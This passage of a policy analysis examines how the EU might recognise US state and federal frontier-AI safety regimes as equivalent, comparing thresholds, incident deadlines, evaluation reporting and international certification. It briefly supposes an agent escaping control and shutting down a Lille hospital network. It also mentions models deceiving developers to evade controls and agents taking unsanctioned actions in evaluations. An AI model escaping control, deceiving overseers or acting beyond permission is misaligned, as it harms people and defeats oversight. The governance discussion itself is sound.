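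The model's status can change later, because the state laws count the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. If the developer uses another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model in all three states.

CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26 as of May 2026. On those figures, roughly five in six models in the EU's top tier would fall outside any state rules that the Commission could recognise. The true share is probably lower, because developers often keep their training compute secret and newer models tend to use more.

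The revenue threshold creates another gap. A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a "large" one. It must publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. The penalty sections in California and New York name only large developers, so this company could miss an incident-reporting deadline without being fined under them.

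The Commission could recognise California's rules only for models that large developers train with more than 10^26 operations, much as its Canadian adequacy decision covers only commercial organisations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would stay under direct European supervision.

### One incident, five deadlines

Suppose the developer has a larger model, trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, it learns that an agent built on this model has escaped the developer's control and shut down the network of the hospital in Lille. One patient has died and others are in danger.

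| Deadline | Who must be told | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2 March, 9 a.m. | A suitable police or public safety authority | All three states: imminent risk of death |
| Wednesday, 3 March | The AI Office | Code of Practice: serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's office; the Illinois agency and attorney general | Loss of control that caused a death |
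| Thursday, 11 March | The AI Office | Code of Practice: a death |
| Tuesday, 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | Loss of control that caused a death |

The two periods may start at different times. Illinois counts from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California counts from when the developer "discovers" the incident, a term the Act does not define. A developer that investigated for a week before reaching a conclusion might argue that its 15 days had only just begun.

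If the AI Office relied on California's rule instead of the Code, the report would be due 13 days later and would go to California's government. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and Illinois has a similar list of permitted recipients. Neither list includes foreign authorities. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could include the AI Office.

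The definitions of an incident matter even more than the deadlines. If the hospital moves its patients in time and nobody is hurt, the developer must still report to the AI Office within two days. The states count a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the developer might owe them no report. They would require one only if the event caused harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, or if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether the states would require a report of the break-in at Hugging Face would likewise depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in this sense.

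### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Few other countries have binding rules that the EU could compare with its own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, covers the EU and nineteen countries, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. The researchers searched official texts for the same terms in each jurisdiction and recorded every relevant provision in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions with monitoring, and serious incident reporting. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

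Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three areas. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and only the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions require sharing the result with a named authority, so most assessments stay with whoever made them.

South Korea's regime is closest to the EU's. Its 2025 Framework Act and a 2026 decree impose binding risk management duties on AI companies across the economy. Like the EU, it uses a capability threshold and can designate models, but its incident reporting rules cover only particular sectors. Japan covers all four areas without any binding law. The United Kingdom mostly assigns risk assessment to public bodies, and none of its risk assessment provisions is binding.

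An assessor who looked mainly at legislation would rank California well ahead of the United Kingdom, although the UK's AI Security Institute may know more about what frontier models can do. The institute tests the models itself, and in July 2026 it reported nineteen cases in which agents took unsanctioned action during its evaluations. California's statute creates no body that tests models.

The mapping is limited for this kind of comparison because it records what texts require, not what companies or regulators do. Schwab and colleagues also acknowledge that the EU's complete coverage partly reflects their method, since they built their categories partly from the AI Act. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries with different indicators and reached a compatible result. Most of the countries had reasonable institutions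 but were weaker on evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What would "the United States" mean?

A European finding of equivalence would matter most for the United States, whose AI safety regime is also the hardest to define. The finding could refer to state statutes, federal testing or promises that companies have made to the White House.

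The statutes are the most solid of these because they bind companies and carry penalties. New York's Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so it applies even to a San Francisco developer with customers in Manhattan. But the federal government is trying to get rid of such laws. As CSIS recounts, the president has asked Congress to override them and, in December 2025, created a task force to challenge them in court. California's Act itself gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. The Commission could therefore recognise California's regime and see it overturned within a year.

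Federal testers have the expertise that the states lack. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But these agreements are voluntary, so other developers could decline to sign one. The federal review of new models under the June 2026 executive order is also voluntary. Relying on such agreements would mean approving individual companies rather than recognising a country.

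The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is an even weaker basis for a finding. A company that ignored it would break no law, and no regulator would have a duty to act. If the company had publicly claimed to follow the accord, the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat the claim as deceptive, as it does with false claims to follow the Data Privacy Framework. Enforcement would then depend on commissioners whom the president can dismiss acting against companies that have just made a deal with him.

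On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the US federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This power is stronger than any the three states have, but it protects American security and could work against a European partner. The AI Office's evaluators could lose access to the model they were supposed to check unless an order like this made an exception for them.

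The United States as a whole has no frontier AI safety regime to recognize, so an accurate finding would probably name one or more state statutes and the authorities that enforce them, and treat CAISI's tests as supporting evidence.

### Equal rules and equal results

Even identical rules can produce different levels of safety. The Seoul commitments are a small test of this, because companies signed the same text. CSIS cites a tracker that graded how well companies kept the commitments and gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. These are outside groups' assessments, and a company may test more than it reports. Still, they are a reason to doubt that similar wording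 in Sacramento and Brussels leads to similar conduct.

The reverse is also possible, because a developer that sells one model in many markets can meet different rules with the same safety measures. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether strict European rules will spread this way. One view is that they will not, because developers will keep one model and vary only the paperwork. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so they become the practical standard everywhere for companies that sign it.

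If the second view is right, comparing results becomes very difficult. Suppose the San Francisco developer's model turns out to be safe in both California and France. Both regimes apply to it, so no one can tell from its record which regime made it safe, or whether the company would have behaved as well without either. The problem is smaller in data protection, because many Japanese companies handle European data mainly under Japanese law.

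An assessor can still look at what each authority does, such as whether it noticed a late report or has ever rejected a safety framework. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents from January 2027, New York's office from January 2028, and the Illinois agency by January 2029. The incident data will be anonymised and combined, so a foreign authority may learn how many incidents a state reviewed but not whether it handled any of them well.

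### Why a test report does not travel

Model evaluation results are the most useful thing one regulator could take from another, since good evaluators are scarce. But suppose the AI Office receives a report from San Francisco that a model failed to help testers plan how to produce a pathogen. The Office cannot use this result without knowing which version the testers evaluated, whether its safeguards were on, and how hard they tried to get a dangerous answer.

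The comparison also needs the number of attempts. If a model would succeed a quarter of the time, ten independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.75^10, or about 6 percent. Ten failures are therefore weak reassurance, while three hundred would be strong evidence against a success rate that high, at least for that way of testing. A summary that reports only that the model failed does not distinguish between these cases.

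Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, argues that evaluation methods are developing faster than the standards that would make their results comparable. He proposes that regulators agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report:

- the exact model and version;
- the evaluators' credentials and their access, from only typing prompts to examining the model's internals;
- the methods they used to bring out its abilities;
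- the statistical methods and results;
- the hazards they tested for;
- the known limitations.

For red teaming, in which testers attack the model on purpose, he also wants to know how long the testers had and what constraints they worked under. A regulator in Tokyo could then check the evaluation against its own standard and skip a duplicate test if the evaluation met it. The two regulators would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, or even use the same tests. The proposal's main attraction is that it is a much smaller step than mutual recognition.

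Even in a common format, a report could be false or omit the most important parts. All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In Illinois, a developer can also stop its auditor from copying materials or taking notes. A foreign regulator would need the details of a biological weapons test to judge it, but those are the details a developer or its government would least want to send abroad.

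The natural place to agree on a format is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are AI institutes and other bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Christoph reports that members increasingly agreed on disclosure at the network's workshops in late 2025, but still had to settle how flexible reports should be and how to assess whole systems as well as models. The United Kingdom, which coordinates the network in 2026, promised to document best practice that year. Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish a template before its enforcement powers began in August, and the network to adopt minimum contents for reports at its next directors' meeting.

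In November 2026, a World Internet Conference report listed comparable and reviewable evaluation evidence among what countries still needed to create. The report came largely from Chinese institutions and companies, and Christoph does not list China among the network's members. Even if the network agrees on a format for this evidence, China, one of the two countries that build most of the leading models, may use another.

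## How would an AI equivalence procedure run, and where could it break down?

No AI equivalence procedure exists yet. The hypothetical one described here draws on Article 45 of the GDPR, the ways American and European regulators assess each other in aviation and medicines, and recent proposals for AI.

Suppose Congress creates a federal AI safety agency in 2028, with its own evaluators and power over testing, internal use and release. Suppose also that the EU has given the Commission the power to recognise foreign regimes. If the Commission recognises the American one, the San Francisco developer can meet some of its AI Act duties by following the agency's rules.

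### From application to suspension

The American government starts by applying, a step that the GDPR lacks. A right to apply, with a deadline for an answer, would be fairer to smaller countries, but the AI Office could have to assess a dozen that have no frontier developer. It could limit the work by making each applicant list the EU duties that compliance with its own rules would replace. A request about incident reporting alone needs far less evidence than one that also covers model evaluations.

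The AI Office then gathers evidence. The easiest way is to read statutes and ask American officials to explain them, which is mostly what the Commission did with Japan. But *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) warns that adding documents to a process the developer controls does not necessarily amount to independent verification. It also argues that the value of a reporting duty depends on the regulator's capacity and sanctions. The Office should therefore ask for case files, such as what the agency did about the last five reports it received late, and send people to watch the agency test a model. Sending observers would be a heavy burden for a unit with a few dozen staff.

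They would also need to know what to look for. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that safety claims rest on choices that developers do not have to disclose as choices, including what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The AI Office could ask the American agency to describe its own tests using this taxonomy.

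Someone outside the negotiations should then give an opinion. One candidate is the panel of 60 scientific experts whose recommendations the Commission already uses under the AI Act, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that Britain's AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The same reasoning favours keeping the experts who judge American testing apart from the officials who negotiate with Washington. The Commission could easily ignore an advisory opinion, while a binding one would let unelected scientists block a foreign policy decision. As a compromise, the Commission could be allowed to depart from the opinion only if it publishes its reasons.

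The Commission decides after the member states vote. It can recognise the whole American regime or only some duties. Under a partial finding, the EU might accept the agency's model evaluations but still require the developer to report incidents to Brussels. The EU would have less to lose if the finding later failed, but the developer would save less work.

The Commission can also attach conditions. It could demand prompt notice of any order that stops the agency from sharing results, and the right to join inspections. It could set an expiry date and list the American institutions on which the equivalence decision depends. It could ask for the agency's findings on internal models, which the AI Act covers only in part. The AI Office should keep its own enforcement powers for emergencies. But each extra condition makes the American government less likely to agree.

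Once recognition is in force, the AI Office can rely on annual reports, retest some models itself or react to particular events. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes an automatic trigger for individual AI systems, which would lose their authorisation if an update or incident pushed their risk or auditability score below a legal threshold. This would be too blunt for a whole country, because one company's accident could immediately end recognition for every American developer. A safer rule would have such an event start a review with a fixed deadline.

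If the foreign regime fails the review, the Commission suspends its equivalence finding. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes suspending a certification for sustained non-compliance. This threshold avoids overreacting to a single lapse, but a regulator that has stopped working can miss a dangerous model before the regulator's failure counts as sustained.

### Who should decide?

The EU could run this procedure alone, as it does for data adequacy. It would control its own standard and could withdraw a finding without anyone's consent, but other authorities would have to repeat the assessments. If ten jurisdictions all assessed one another, they would need 90 one-way findings (10 × 9).

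Two governments could instead negotiate an agreement, as governments have done in aviation. Ten jurisdictions would still need 45 agreements to cover every pair, but both sides could obtain inspection rights and a settled way to handle disputes. But each side has a reason to assess the other leniently, since a harsh assessment invites one in return.

An international body could assess each jurisdiction once, so ten jurisdictions would need only ten assessments. Its members would have to agree on a minimum standard and trust the same assessors.

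### An organisation that certifies countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) describe such a body in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, not companies, and would not cover military AI. It would check whether a country has adopted common standards and can reliably enforce them. National regulators would continue to supervise developers.

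In one possible version of the standards, a country would have to license models trained with more than a set number of operations (for example, 10^24), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Trager and colleagues expected the threshold for models, which is a tenth of the EU's current one, to change as algorithms improved.

Participating countries would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Aviation has a similar arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits countries' safety oversight but leaves enforcement to governments. If the American FAA finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the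 United States.

Punishing an offender is costly, so governments often leave it to others. The IAIO could therefore make the import and export bans a condition of certification. A country that wanted to spare an offender would then have to change its own law and risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the arrangement harder to start. If one key market left, others might follow, and the bans could become voluntary or the regime could collapse.

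Trager and colleagues also expect countries to worry about industrial secrets. National regulators would act as a "firewall", inspecting developers and passing on only what the IAIO needs. For sensitive evidence, the IAIO could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which restricted foreign intelligence to a small number of staff and punished leaks. They concede that leading countries would probably still withhold some information that others need.

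The import ban would also have to pass the World Trade Organization's necessity test. The result depends on how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a ban based on agreed standards would probably pass if it reduced the risks.

The best evidence for their approach comes from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publicly lists the countries whose rules are weak. They cite figures showing that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. This suggests that outside assessment can change national law, although they note that the effect of assessment on money laundering is hard to measure.

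The import ban would be much harder to enforce for AI than a ban on an airline. If the United States lost its certificate, a software supplier to the hospital in Lille might still use an American model to write part of its code, and customs officers could not tell by looking at the code.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would instead allow only countries with a certified regime to import the most advanced chips, and would have an international agency monitor companies and data centres directly. He defends the comparison with nuclear energy against the objection that software is intangible, arguing that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible facilities. His argument assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. If developers learn to train frontier models with fewer or scattered chips, the agency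 would have much less to inspect.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that the idea of an IAEA for AI is contested and that several overlapping institutions may develop instead of a single organisation. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major players, which would be faster but might have less legitimacy elsewhere.

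By October 2026, 20 other countries had signed an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU backed it, but the United States opposed international regulation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November, Brussels was looking towards a global deal after the American midterm elections (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A body that monitors AI safety would still have a much more limited role than one that certifies countries and restricts their trade.

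### A president dismisses the evaluators

Suppose the Commission recognises the American agency in 2029. Two years later, a new president dismisses its head and most of its evaluators. The statute stays the same and the San Francisco developer files the same documents, but the agency has few evaluators left to read them.

The developer has one model on sale in Europe and plans to release another in six weeks. In this example, a European evaluation takes eight weeks. The table compares a court ruling that annuls the finding immediately, as happened to Privacy Shield, with a phased withdrawal on a timetable the Commission wrote into the finding. Weeks are counted from the ruling or the withdrawal notice.

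| Week | Immediate invalidation | Phased withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All AI Act duties apply to the model on sale. The developer has no European evaluation and is probably in breach. | American evaluations no longer count for new models. The model on sale keeps its status, but the developer must report incidents directly to the AI Office. |
| 1 | The developer and its competitors all look for outside evaluators. | The European evaluation of the new model begins. The developer sends the AI Office its full American test results for the old one. |
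| 2 | The AI Office asks for a European risk assessment that does not exist yet. | The AI Office studies the American results and can order corrective measures. |
| 6 | The new model is due. The developer must delay its European release or break the law. | The developer delays the European release by three weeks. |
| 9 | The first evaluations finish. The developer may still be waiting for its own. | The new model goes on sale, and evaluation of the old one begins. |
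| 12 | The developer is still liable for the breach, even if it is cooperating. | The American government's deadline to restore the agency. If it has done so, the Commission stops the withdrawal. |
| 26 | Even the last developers in the queue should have their results. | Recognition ends. The old model must meet all AI Act duties. |

In theory, immediate invalidation fully protects Europeans, but the AI Office would probably hesitate to order a model off the market if many hospitals and employers relied on it. The threat of a fine wouldn't create more evaluators either. If five developers each needed one model evaluated and only two teams could do the work, the last result would arrive 24 weeks after the teams started. The Code of Practice lets developers go without outside evaluators if they can't find suitable ones, so the rush might even lead to less checking.

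Phased withdrawal lets the evaluators deal with new models first, which makes sense because nobody in Europe has used those yet. But the old model stays on sale for up to 26 weeks while its American regulator barely functions, which is acceptable only if the AI Office can intervene from the first day. The president could also rehire a few people just before week 12, so the Commission should check that the agency has resumed testing as well as filled its posts.

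Both timetables may start too late. The adequacy decision for the Data Privacy Framework stayed in force after the FTC lost its independence, and an AI equivalence decision could likewise stay in force while the Commission considered what to do. If the decision included a trigger tied to the agency's leadership and testing capacity, the dismissals would start the review automatically.

### Why the procedure might fail anyway

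The GDPR allows up to four years between reviews of an adequacy decision, which looks far too slow for AI. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the top model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would change about 29 times between two reviews. One counterargument is that the Commission would be recognising a regulator rather than a particular model, and a competent regulator should be able to handle new models.

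This is right about matters such as independence and penalties, which change slowly. Tests and compute thresholds can become outdated within months, so the Commission could review them every six months and review the institutions every two or three years. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly combines mutual recognition with periodic updates of safety standards. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), financial authorities adjust the thresholds for reporting suspicious transactions over time instead of fixing them in law.

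Secrecy is harder to deal with. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence and national security rules from their survey partly because governments often do not publish them, so a secret rule looks the same as a missing one. An assessor in Brussels would face the same problem. Joint inspections would help, because a visiting evaluator can watch a sensitive test without taking the results home. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, as Martino Lena notes. A company or its government might refuse to let them in, and the Commission could then decline to recognise the duties it could not check.

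Trade pressure has already led to some lenient adequacy findings, and access to the best AI models may be worth more than easier data transfers. An independent opinion would make leniency more visible without preventing it. An expiry date would at least force the Commission to defend each renewal in public.

Relying on one regulator can also spread its mistakes, as the 737 MAX showed. Suppose each of six authorities has a 50 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw in a model's evaluation. If all six check independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5^6, or about 1.6 percent. If five rely on the sixth, the chance is 50 percent. The real difference is smaller, because six authorities reading the same developer's report are likely to miss the same things.

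The AI Office could reduce this danger by retesting a random fifth of the models the American agency had approved. If the agency had wrongly approved ten, the Office would have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of retesting at least one of them, although it would still have to find the flaw. *Beyond Training* also draws on aviation to argue that accident investigators should be separate from regulators and companies. An investigator who had not approved the model would have less reason to play down a mistake, and could warn every authority that relied on the approval.

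None of these repairs gives the EU much leverage over the United States. The Commission can refuse recognition, but European companies would still want the American models. Belfield's chip restrictions would not help much either, because they build on export controls that the US government already runs.

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is more optimistic. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that she thinks the United States is reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws. If so, the Commission could recognise parts of the American system as they mature. But court rulings usually come after someone has suffered harm, so they would be a poor substitute for testing a model before release.

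Christoph thinks the EU's leverage comes from its 450 million consumers. If European evaluation and reporting requirements are cheap to meet and other regulators can use the results, developers may adopt them everywhere to avoid preparing several versions. He concedes that countries trying to build their own AI industries may prefer their own rules. Recognition could therefore reward an American regime that Congress already wanted, but it probably could not persuade Congress to create such a regime.

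### A route for individual developers

A developer in an unrecognised country still needs a way into the European market. The Commission already deals with such developers directly. In late August 2026, it asked more than 30 firms, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures, Arab48 reports.

The AI Office could approve the Hangzhou company much as data protection authorities approve binding corporate rules. The company would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its model is acceptably safe for a particular use. It would also accept outside audits, give evaluators access to the model before release, and appoint the EU representative that the AI Act already requires.

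Accredited certifiers could do part of the checking. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes IAF and ILAC, international networks that help countries accept each other's certificates and test results, as a foundation, but says they must first be extended to AI. Another difficulty is that methods for testing AI vary so much that results are hard to verify or reproduce, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). That paper recommends modular templates, so a company could reuse most of its safety case and add the parts that a particular regulator requires.

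Approving companies one at a time takes more work per developer than recognising a country. It may still be manageable if, as Belfield thinks, international governance of frontier AI can focus on five to ten very large companies. But, as with standard contractual clauses, a company's promises would not bind its government. If Beijing prohibited a company from disclosing a dangerous test result, the AI Office would have to end the approval, but it might not find out about the prohibition.

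For countries that cannot afford their own regulator, Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could monitor companies as a service while the home government imposed the penalties. They also warn that monitoring companies directly as a condition of trade could make a country's certification less valuable. The EU would face the same problem if it made individual approval too convenient, because the San Francisco developer would then have little reason to lobby Congress for an agency the Commission could recognise.
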